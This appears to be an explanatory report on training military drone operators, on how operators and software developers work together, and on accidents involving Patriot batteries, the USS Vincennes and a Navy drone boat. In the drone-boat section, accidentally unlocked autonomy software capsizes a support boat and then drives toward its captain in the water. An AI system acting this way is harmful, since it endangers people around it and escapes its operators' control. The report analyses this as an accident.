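An operator can understand false alarms without writing code. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The software is 95% accurate on both kinds of object, so it flags 95% of the targets and ignores 95% of the other objects. The numbers below show how many objects it flags on average, so some are not whole.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
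|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged objects that are real is

(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990) = 9.5 / 59 ≈ 16%

The software flags about 59 objects, but only 9 or 10 of them are targets. An operator who has heard "95% accurate" could easily assume that 56 of the 59 are. There are 99 other objects for every target, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

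The software is still useful because it reduces the number of objects the operator must examine from 1,000 to 59, while flagging nearly all of the 10 targets. An object it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being a target. The operator should treat a flag as a reason to look closer, never as an identification.

The same software's flags are more likely to be right where targets are common. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, it would flag 475 of them and 25 other objects, so 95% of its flags would be right. A crew that learned to trust the software over an armored column would trust it far too much over a road full of farm traffic. Even at 99% accuracy, with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, it would flag about 10 targets and 10 other objects, so half its flags would be wrong.

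This arithmetic also shows which failures an operator can notice. If snow raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the number of flags jumps from 59 to more than 200, and the crew will see that something is wrong. But if the enemy starts covering vehicles with netting and the software finds only half of them, the number of flags falls from 59 to about 55. Nobody would notice, because the number normally varies by about seven in either direction between batches of 1,000 objects. A crew could look for this kind of failure by flying over a few netted vehicles of its own and seeing whether the software flags them.

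An instructor could teach all this in an hour or two. To use it, the operator needs three numbers: how often the software detects real targets, how often it flags things that aren't targets, and roughly how common targets are in the area. Intelligence staff can estimate the last number. The first two have to come from tests in similar conditions, and operators usually don't see detailed test results. Without these numbers, even a well-taught operator knows only that false alarms may be common.

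### The case for short, practical courses

Courses are short mainly because armed forces need a lot of operators soon. When Fort Rucker in Alabama launched an advanced course on small attack drones, Major Wolf Amacker said the aim was to train ["the most people, the quickest"], according to Army Times' *Fort Rucker launches its first ever advanced drone training course* (2025). Ukrainian experience partly supports short courses, since soldiers there can learn a drone's autonomous features in a day or less, but learning to be a pilot takes months.

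Extra weeks also reduce the number of graduates. Gourgues says the 15X course is limited by space, because his barracks are full. Lengthening it from 15 weeks to 20 with the same number of beds would cut annual graduates by a quarter, from 770 to fewer than 580. A unit that doesn't get a trained operator as a result will give the drone to someone with even less training.

Detailed lessons also go out of date quickly. If instructors change the material for every class, a month spent on one vendor's recognition software may be of little use a year later. The Carnegie Mellon course suggests that six weeks are enough to teach some lasting principles, including a little model training, as long as the teaching is practical. Knowing more about AI does not guarantee better judgment. In the West Point study, people with a stronger AI background were no better than others at resisting wrong advice.

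### The case for deeper education

The most detailed argument for deeper education comes from an officer who ran operations for a battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division during a deployment to the Middle East. The officer, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes a computer at a single launch site that could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. A brigade with several such sites could face hundreds of feeds. Software does the first round of detection, and people have to check its most important findings, pick out false positives and resolve contradictions.

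If each of 20 feeds shows 1,000 objects during a shift and the software flags 59 of them, as in the earlier example, people have 1,180 flags to check, of which about 190 are correct. At 20 seconds each, checking them all would take one person more than six and a half hours. Somebody also has to decide which flags to check first, and whether a sudden rise in flags means more enemy vehicles or a software fault.

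The officer adds that during a single operation, vendors may update the software and the enemy may change tactics. Soldiers near the front may then have to update recognition models or change how the network is set up. Many soldiers operate drones in addition to their main job, and the officer thinks neither this arrangement nor a short qualification course can produce the necessary skills. The officer wants a permanent career field with repeated technical education, but does not expect its members to become programmers.

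Major General Jason Slider, the commander of the special operations school, told Task & Purpose that the Army created the 390A career field because managing robots was too demanding to learn from a single course that adds a qualification to a soldier's record. Tucker (2026) reports in *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* that the Special Forces' training chief agrees, and thinks the job takes more than drone pilots and mechanics. Modern War Institute's *Fighting with Robots* proposes starting earlier, by introducing future officers to robotics, coding and AI principles at West Point and in university officer training.

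These are informed opinions, and some come from people whose schools would grow if the Army agreed. The 82nd Airborne officer's account is the strongest because it describes the work on a deployment. It shows that the work is hard, but it does not compare soldiers with more and less education, so it cannot show how much training would help.

Much of the disagreement disappears if different people do the two kinds of work. A brigade needs many soldiers who can fly, repair and double-check, and a few who can work out why the software has started to fail. Giving every operator 19 weeks of coding would be wasteful, but they should all get lessons on false alarms, since a day would cover the basics. The Army could cheaply test whether that extra day helps by giving it to half of each 15X class, then showing all the students the same video with some wrong labels and counting how many of those labels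 they accept.

### New career fields and a new command

The Pentagon may soon reorganize these jobs. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address a purchasing system too slow to keep up with the technology. The team setting it up, called Project Agincourt, also helps decide who will operate the robots.

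A November 30 memo from the project's leaders set deadlines, Vincent (2026) reported two days later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project was to direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics by December 4 and consult Congress on the command's powers by December 31. The Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. The command should begin limited operations by October 1, 2027. It needs legislation to become a full combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

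As of December 5, there was no public report that the guidance on career fields had been issued. It may have been issued without a public announcement, since the memo that set the deadline was itself an internal document that reached the press.

On October 1 the Army's acting secretary ordered posts for 390A technicians and 15X specialists in all applicable units, Slayton reported. A memo of the same date ordered the Army to create a separate command for future and autonomous systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

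Any such guidance would need to address which part of the Army should train and manage drone operators. Gourgues defends keeping the 15X in the aviation branch because large drones share the sky with crewed aircraft. The 82nd Airborne officer would put small-drone specialists in the infantry and other ground combat branches, as the Army already does with mortar crews, but leave the largest drones to aviation. They disagree mainly about small drones, which soldiers in any branch may already fly without being a 15X.

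## How do operators and developers work together?

Drone operators in every branch will run into faults they cannot fix. For example, if the recognition software misses trucks in fog, someone with access to the model and its training data has to change it. That person is usually a developer who works far from the operation and will learn about the problem only if the crew reports it.

### From a fault report to a new version

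Suppose a drone's software often misses parked trucks in fog. The crew reports this, ideally with the video and a note of the time, place, weather and software version. A developer then runs the same video through the software to find the cause. If the software misses the trucks again, the fault is probably in the model. If it finds them, the cause may be something on the drone, such as an overheated computer.

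If the fault is in the model, the developer gathers and labels pictures of trucks in fog, then retrains the model on both the new pictures and the old ones. Crews may have to fly extra missions to film the trucks.

Testing has to cover clear weather too, because training changes the weights the model uses in all conditions. Suppose the old version finds 95% of trucks in clear weather and 60% in fog, and a tenth of the trucks are in fog. Overall it finds 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of them. If the new version finds 85% in fog but only 92% in clear weather, its overall figure is 91.3%. The developer has fixed the fault that the crew reported but made the software slightly worse overall, which a test using only foggy pictures would not show.

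After testing, the developer releases the new version and the unit installs it. The operators then need retraining because they learned to search foggy fields by eye and rely on the software in sunshine, and neither habit quite suits the new version.

Much of this depends on the first report.

| What the operator reports | What the developer can do next |
|---|---|
| "It doesn't work." | Ask what happened |
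| "It missed some trucks this week." | Search the week's video, if anyone kept it |
| "At 06:20, in fog, version 3.2 missed four of six parked trucks from about 800 meters. The thermal camera showed all six." | Replay those minutes, try earlier versions on them, and check how much fog the training data contained |

An operator can write the last report without knowing how a model works. A developer with only the second report might have 100 hours of video, including two hours of fog. If the developer watched 50 random one-minute clips, on average only one would show fog, and it might not contain a truck.

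Even a good report from operators leaves out some of what developers need to know. *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026) describes a foreign company whose drones were used in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. Feedback from the troops did not give the company a full picture of how its drones were performing. Its developers got that only when they went to the front and flew the drones themselves, which a company representative called completely different from working on military ranges. Soldiers could not easily convey their understanding of the problem in a message, nor could developers easily convey what they knew about possible solutions.

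### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps dealt with this by bringing developers to its exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps and a group of companies developed the corps's version of the Maven Smart System. This software marks possible targets in images from satellites and other sensors, then passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. The analysts and artillery staff who use it don't operate robots, but like robot operators, they have to work with recognition software that other people wrote.

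The work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release. Each cycle fed into a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced finding, checking, prioritizing and attacking targets. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with soldiers firing live rounds at practice targets. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, could set new goals for each cycle instead of deciding requirements years ahead. At least 21 companies took part. Sometimes several worked on the same task so that the corps could compare their approaches.

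In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could be improved, so the developers revised it with them until it performed better across different conditions. Probasco describes this as rapid but does not say how many days it took or how much the accuracy improved. The project had hired a separate company, MORSE, to evaluate the software continuously, and soldiers could see during exercises whether a change had worked.

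Soldiers also sometimes switched an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling, which was quicker and didn't require a developer. They then had to search the images themselves, but they weren't relying on bad labels.

Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting which features they found useful or frustrating. Engineers from Palantir, which supplied the user interface, also went on several of the corps's deployments abroad. They believed this closeness let them improve the software faster.

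In the exercise, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison measures efficiency, not how often the targets were correct. Probasco also relies largely on interviews with people who worked on the project and had reason to think well of it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that soldiers and developers can revise software every few months than that each revision improved it.

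The collaboration has lasted. The Pentagon now describes Scarlet Dragon as an event held three times a year, and in 2026 it decided to make Maven a program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Program-of-record status should give the software steadier funding than the mostly temporary contracts that paid for its early development.

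### Ukrainian workshops and manufacturers

Ukrainian units make many changes to their drones without waiting for the manufacturer. Modern War Institute interviewed Ukrainian Marines in January 2025 about the workshops inside their drone battalions, each staffed by 10 to 12 specialized soldiers. These soldiers replace antennas and controllers, build and test battery packs, print spare parts and adapt explosives for drones to carry. They also install software that stops a drone from broadcasting its identity or location. If Russian forces jam a radio frequency, the pilots tell the workshop, and together they can often change frequencies and tactics within hours.

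Kuzan writes in *NATO Must Learn from Ukraine's Frontline Drone Labs*, an article for CEPA, that virtually every Ukrainian unit now has such a workshop. One commander, Andriy Khoma, says the effectiveness of his units' FPV missions rose from around 30% to 70% after they set up workshops. If effectiveness means hits per drone, the average number of drones needed for a hit fell from about 3.3 to 1.4. A faster supply of working drones could plausibly make a large difference, but the pilots may also have gained experience and the drones themselves may have improved.

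For other changes, soldiers go directly to the manufacturers. Berthelsen and Hartmann describe soldiers messaging factories over Signal and Telegram, and company staff working inside frontline units. Some companies also train the pilots. Wild Hornets, which makes interceptor drones, runs courses on its own products, so it can teach pilots about a change and hear their complaints at the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that one battalion has a group that does only research and development. Its members test new and upgraded equipment at frontline positions, and the battalion puts manufacturers in touch with other units.

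CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, an account of a conference in Warsaw, quotes a speaker who said that Ukrainians do in three days what takes NATO three months or three years. The speaker was boasting, not reporting a measurement, but the workshops' frequency changes make the claim believable for small jobs.

TechRadar's *The second life of drones* attributes some poor drone designs to manufacturers that sign large contracts and then never hear from the troops. ReDrone, a Ukrainian workshop, processes more than 1,000 drones a month and strips those with bad airframes or defective fiber-optic coils for parts.

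Testing in Ukraine is fast and realistic, but often brief. Suppose a workshop changes a drone's software and the change causes a crash in one flight out of 20. There is about a 60% chance that ten test flights would all succeed (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The workshop would need about 60 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Few units can spare the time, so some faults will appear only in combat.

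Published accounts also make field changes look more successful than they are. Berthelsen and Hartmann, who drew mainly on news coverage, warn that it rarely includes failed changes. Many of the soldiers in their examples had worked in software or engineering before the war, and one lieutenant has a doctorate in data mining. Such people are concentrated in a few leading units. An army that copied the workshops without similar recruits would probably get slower and worse results.

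The workshops also depend on developers for some software fixes. Modern War Institute lists tasks involving parts, radios, explosives and flight software, but not retraining a recognition model. A soldier can fit a better antenna without the manufacturer's help, but if the software mistakes puddles for metal, the unit will usually need the company that holds the model and the training data.

### The US Army's robotics technicians

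The U.S. Army is trying to put some of this skill inside the force with its new 390A robotics technicians. Tucker describes their real job as constant adaptation. Fletcher reported that they are supposed to solve problems in the field and find new uses for drones. A technician could turn a crew's complaint about fog into a report a developer can use, or fix the fault if the unit owns the code.

Technicians also advise commanders, so they need to understand the mission as well as the robots. The program's architect told Lawrence that units at brigade level and above did not understand how to fit robots into their operations.

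The main limitation is that there are few technicians. The first class of ten graduated in October, and they are to serve at brigade and group level, where one person may have to support thousands of soldiers. A Ukrainian drone battalion may have ten specialists in its workshop alone. The Army intends to train more technicians. The first class graduated only two months ago, so there is little evidence of what they have changed in the field.

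### May operators write software?

AI coding tools could let ordinary operators make some software changes themselves. The Pentagon's latest software rules neither specifically permit nor forbid this. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, mentions operational users mainly as people who give feedback. Programs that use the Pentagon's preferred software acquisition process must sign agreements that commit users to stay involved throughout development.

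But the instruction covers nearly all of the department's software, including programs that people build on "low/no-code" platforms by arranging ready-made parts. It also encourages staff to contribute code to projects outside their own jobs, where the projects' maintainers review it. This most likely means that operators may write software, but their work has to pass the same checks as anyone else's.

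Suppose a drone operator uses AI to write a script that changes what the drone does when its radio link fails. The operator must use an approved AI tool and may not paste nonpublic code or documents into a public chatbot. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", so somebody has to review the script for bugs, security holes and safety problems, as they would handwritten code. A person must also approve it, because the change affects safety. The unit then needs test results, a list of the script's components and a record of the AI model that helped write it. The software should also include a way to recover if the change goes wrong.

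The operator would probably count as the script's developer and share responsibility for it. The instruction holds developers and their teams "fully accountable" for code they produce with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this as a sign that personnel could be in trouble if things go badly.

These checks would be hard to complete during a battle. The instruction tells the department to automate testing and leave decisions to the lowest practical level, which should help, but it has no special procedure for emergency changes in combat. A unit can request an exception through an online portal. The instruction exempts software developed with research and prototype funding until it enters operational use.

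Some soldiers already write their own tools. DefenseScoop reported that the Army had withdrawn VECTOR, a soldier-made AI tool that helps soldiers prepare for promotion boards, for a compliance review. An Army official still praised it as an example of soldiers using Army platforms to solve their own problems. *Expert-Driven AI-Assisted Development*, from the Marine Corps Detachment at the Presidio of Monterey, invites even experts with no programming background to build tools with AI. It is a local procedure rather than Pentagon policy.

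This will probably become more common, because the Pentagon wants to buy AI coding tools that work in the field, according to DefenseScoop. Its own guidance, Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, cites research showing that organizations that adopt AI coding quickly without matching oversight get more duplicated code and declining quality. Errors are more serious in the lost-link script than in a promotion tool, because they could send an armed drone in the wrong direction rather than just waste a soldier's time.

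### How fast should software change?

Fast fixes matter most when the enemy is adapting. If Russian forces change their jamming every 30 days, a workshop that responds in one day gives its pilots a working fix for 29 days out of 30. A company that needs 90 days delivers a fix for jamming that has already changed three times. A fix for fog is still useful after 90 days because fog comes back every year.

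The danger of an untested change depends on what it controls and how many machines receive it. A unit may lose one drone to a bad antenna, but a bad recognition model sent to 5,000 drones could put the same wrong label on 5,000 screens. It therefore makes sense to let workshops change radios within hours, but to require separate testing before anyone changes the software that identifies targets. Releasing a new model to a few crews first would also limit the damage if it is faulty. War on the Rocks proposes that engineers try out new programs in isolated environments that can read a military platform's live data but not change anything on it. Developers could then experiment quickly and keep the slower checks for programs that prove useful.

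Even a well-tested update can make an operator's training outdated. The Army's drone course lasts 105 days (15 weeks), so with a 90-day update cycle, students could graduate after the version they first learned has been replaced. A change in the software's mistakes is more dangerous than a new button, which operators notice at once, because the screen looks the same. A crew that has learned to distrust target locks near trees may keep checking there after an update fixes the problem, and miss new errors near buildings.

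The September instruction requires training for developers and for the staff who buy software, but does not require units to retrain operators after an update. Developers could include a short note with each release describing where the software has improved and where it has become worse, and crews could practice on a few minutes of video showing both. Units also need to record which version each drone carries, especially if workshops have modified some of them. Otherwise a developer may test a fault on a different version from the drone's. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that widespread field changes make it harder to keep equipment compatible, which would be a particular problem for countries that fight alongside allies.

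Company engineers make frequent updates easier, but a unit can come to depend on them. Palantir's engineers deployed with the 18th Airborne Corps. But an engineer may be unable to reach a unit under fire, and an engineer working remotely cannot help if the enemy cuts communications. Modern War Institute notes that American forces could be fighting thousands of miles from their manufacturers. Ukraine's workshops are closer to the fighting, but this exposes them to artillery and missiles, so some have moved into vehicles. One Lithuanian-built mobile workshop costs about $36,000 and lets two technicians work for up to two days without outside power.

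Another weakness is that the work can depend on companies' willingness to take financial risks. Probasco found that some companies started work on Maven before they had a contract or took part at a loss. This helped the corps, but a smaller company might not be able to afford it, and any company could stop. Close ties also carry a risk of corruption, as Berthelsen and Hartmann note about Ukraine, where commanders have considerable discretion and manufacturers work closely with their units.

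The Pentagon can reduce this dependence by buying the right to maintain and modify its software, which the September instruction requires for its preferred software acquisition process. Those rights are useful only if someone in the unit has the skill to use them. The 18th Airborne Corps could find out how much it depends on company engineers by running one Scarlet Dragon exercise without them.

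## What happens when operators misread or mishandle the system?

Company engineers can help a unit between missions, but an operator with a minute to decide has only the screen, the rest of the crew and their own training. Three American cases are documented well enough to reconstruct such moments. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a Navy drone boat overturned the boat towing it in 2025. Patriot and the Vincennes's Aegis combat system are not robots, and they followed programmed rules instead of models trained on examples, but their crews had much the same job as a robot's operator.

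### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The missile seemed to be heading straight for the crew. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

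The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and its failure to reply. The criteria were broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The operators believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and followed their rules for self-defense.

The Tornado did not reply partly because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit might not have displayed a warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power supply failure might have disabled that code too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through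 a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew was fully trained, but the Army had taught it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered general types of threat, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognizing false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It listed eight contributory factors, none of them a mistake by the crew. They included the software's criteria, the firing doctrine and training, and the route that planners had given the aircraft.

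The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in the war a substantial success because it engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. As with the drone camera's false alarms, the share was high because real targets were so rare.

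### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until a launcher returned to "ready".

Less than two weeks later, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to interference between Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker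 found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the missile, and the strike killed the pilot.

According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, where an operator has to authorize each engagement. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the board already knew that the missile on the screen was false.

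The board's report is classified, so this account depends heavily on Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on a later review of the accidents. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he also had a position to defend. But his account is detailed and fits the Defense Science Board's finding that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software.

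The Army board blamed crew training as well as the director. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board's criticism of "rote drills" and its view that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. A crew could become very fast at the launch procedure without ever practicing how to question a target. The Army had reduced its Patriot crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Tests before the 2003 war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not include this information.

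The Army has since added incidents like these to its courses, and trainees learn to question the system's identifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airport. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used recordings from the ship's computers to reconstruct the next seven minutes.

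Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. It recorded a steady climb and a type of identification code that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can use it too. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a code associated with Iranian F-14s on a separate indicator. That indicator picked up replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

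Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. American ships sent nine radio warnings but got no answer. The airliner's pilot was busy with takeoff and air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. One crew member jumped up and said the approaching aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

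In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. Aegis recorded it climbing, from 11,000 feet at a range of 15 nautical miles to 12,950 feet at 10 nautical miles. Several men later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it was falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

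The crew therefore disregarded correct information from the system, but their case differs from that of the fighter pilot who switched off an AI assistant because he distrusted it. The crew believed a misleading code on one display, then listened to one another instead of reading the altitude on another display. There is no sign that anyone saw the climb on a display and decided that Aegis was wrong. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their own displays, so exactly what they saw is unknown.

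Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator reported a descent because of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a threat unconsciously changes the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft, and that he or his listeners had mistaken it for the altitude.

*Machine Failing* discusses another explanation, from Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction. The airliner's first track number was 4474. Aegis may have automatically replaced it with 4131, a number assigned by another American ship, USS Sides. The old number then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so a crew member who asked for 4474 would have received data about the wrong aircraft.

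Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships because no two aircraft had shared a number at the same time. But his own timeline shows that one operator still used the old number, 4474, about two minutes before the launch. The operator selected it for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two other men remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it was about 380. The close match suggests a mix-up, but nothing shows that the coordinator looked at that aircraft, which was at 11,900 feet, well above 7,800.

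The Navy had given the crew its highest readiness ratings, and in one exercise near the Philippines they had picked out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. But they had deployed at short notice, missed two exercises designed for the Middle East, and never been in combat. Rogers had also moved coordination of air defense from its usual post to his more experienced adviser. The officer left in that post had not completed his qualification, so the ship lost a useful second check. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the approaching drones fly like airliners.

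He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role, and that nobody deserved punishment. General George Crist, the regional commander, issued a letter of censure to Rogers's adviser for not checking the reports, but the defense secretary ordered him to withdraw it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mostly blamed Iran for allowing an airliner to fly into a battle. He also asked for displays that would make crucial information stand out and show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

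Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely mainly on people's memories. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor.

### The drone boat

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of a California harbor for a test when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

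The most detailed public account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, extracted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). It describes a drone boat whose autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the software.

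Once the software was running, it tried to keep the drone 80 meters from every other object. If the towrope was shorter than that, the drone could not get far enough away from the towboat. The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. After his boat capsized, the drone turned and drove towards him, which the 80-meter rule does not explain. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out of the water. He was not seriously injured. The accident took about three minutes.

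Releasing the lock allowed the software to start, but Manson does not explain what started it. The accounts also do not describe the dock operator's training or what the operator was trying to do. L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator was not one of its employees and the software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed craft, including other manufacturers'. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Since there is little public evidence about the cause, these fixes are a useful clue to what the investigators thought had gone wrong.

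In a separate accident in July 2025, two drone boats collided during another test off California. The dock operator's mistake is not evidence of what caused that collision.

### Different mistakes, different remedies

Telling every operator to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes's crew, who needed to pay more attention to what Aegis had recorded. The table gives estimates of how four changes would have affected each accident.

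| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 | Vincennes | Drone boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait longer before acting | Would probably have prevented it | Might have exposed the false track | Uncertain, since the airliner was still approaching and not answering | No effect, since nobody intended to act |
| Rely more on the system's data | No effect; the crew already did | No effect; the data were wrong | Might have prevented it | Does not apply |
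| Display the mode or the change in altitude clearly | Little effect | Might have prevented it | Would have made the mistake easier to notice | Might have warned people sooner |
| Add a physical lock | Little effect | Could have helped if separate from the "ready" setting | Little effect | Would probably have prevented it |

Crews that trust a system too much need practice with false alarms and a source of information that does not depend on the same software. In the Tornado case, a working link to headquarters could have been that source. The British review also recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after takeoff, which would catch a fault that neither crew could see.

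The crew of the Vincennes needed a quick way to check spoken reports. Crowe suggested that a senior air defense officer confirm important ones, such as a report that an aircraft is descending, especially if they arrive just before the captain fires. Rogers's adviser could have checked the reported descent by glancing at the altitude reading.

The F/A-18 accident involved both too much trust and what psychologists call a mode error, an action that would be right if the system were in a different mode. The director needed a display that read "launcher will fire when ready", or a separate command to fire, because better judgment about missiles would not have helped him predict what "ready" would do.

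Training does less to prevent slips like the dock operator's, because the person may already know what to do. Suppose an operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally releasing the lock during each test. Over 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one accidental release is about 63%. If the software also requires a second, independent action that people perform by mistake 1 time in 100, the chance falls to about 1%. An "Are you sure?" box on the same screen would help less, because people get used to clicking it. A button on the boat is better because someone has to go there to press it.

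Remedies can cause new problems. The standby procedure introduced after the Tornado's loss meant that an order to prepare a launcher could cause it to fire. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile may arrive before the Air Force gives permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

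### How much does "human error" explain?

Most of these accidents involved an identifiable human mistake. The tactical director gave an order without allowing for the mode, the Vincennes's coordinator reported a descent that was not happening, and the dock operator sent the wrong message. Individual judgment can also make a difference. On the nearby USS Sides, two crew members thought Flight 655 was a civilian flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. The Vincennes's crew could have reached the same conclusion, but it was harder for them because the airliner was heading toward their ship while they were fighting gunboats.

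A useful test of an operator's error is whether another person with the same training and equipment would probably have done the same. In the Tornado case, another crew almost certainly would have, since this one followed its training and rules. "Human error" therefore explains very little unless it includes the people who wrote the software's criteria and planned the training. The drone boat case is similar, because every operator slips eventually. The F/A-18 case is less clear, because a more experienced director might have remembered the mode.

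The explanation works best for the Vincennes, where a glance at the altitude would have contradicted the reports of a descent, but the equipment's design also made the mistake easier to make. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, and the smaller readouts gave a number without showing whether it was rising. *Machine Failing* quotes Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and recalls demanding an indicator for changes in altitude. Without it, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Jaffe also says that the Navy reviewed the software's requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours. His recollection is decades old and supports his own side of the argument, but Crowe's request for a very similar indicator makes it more believable.

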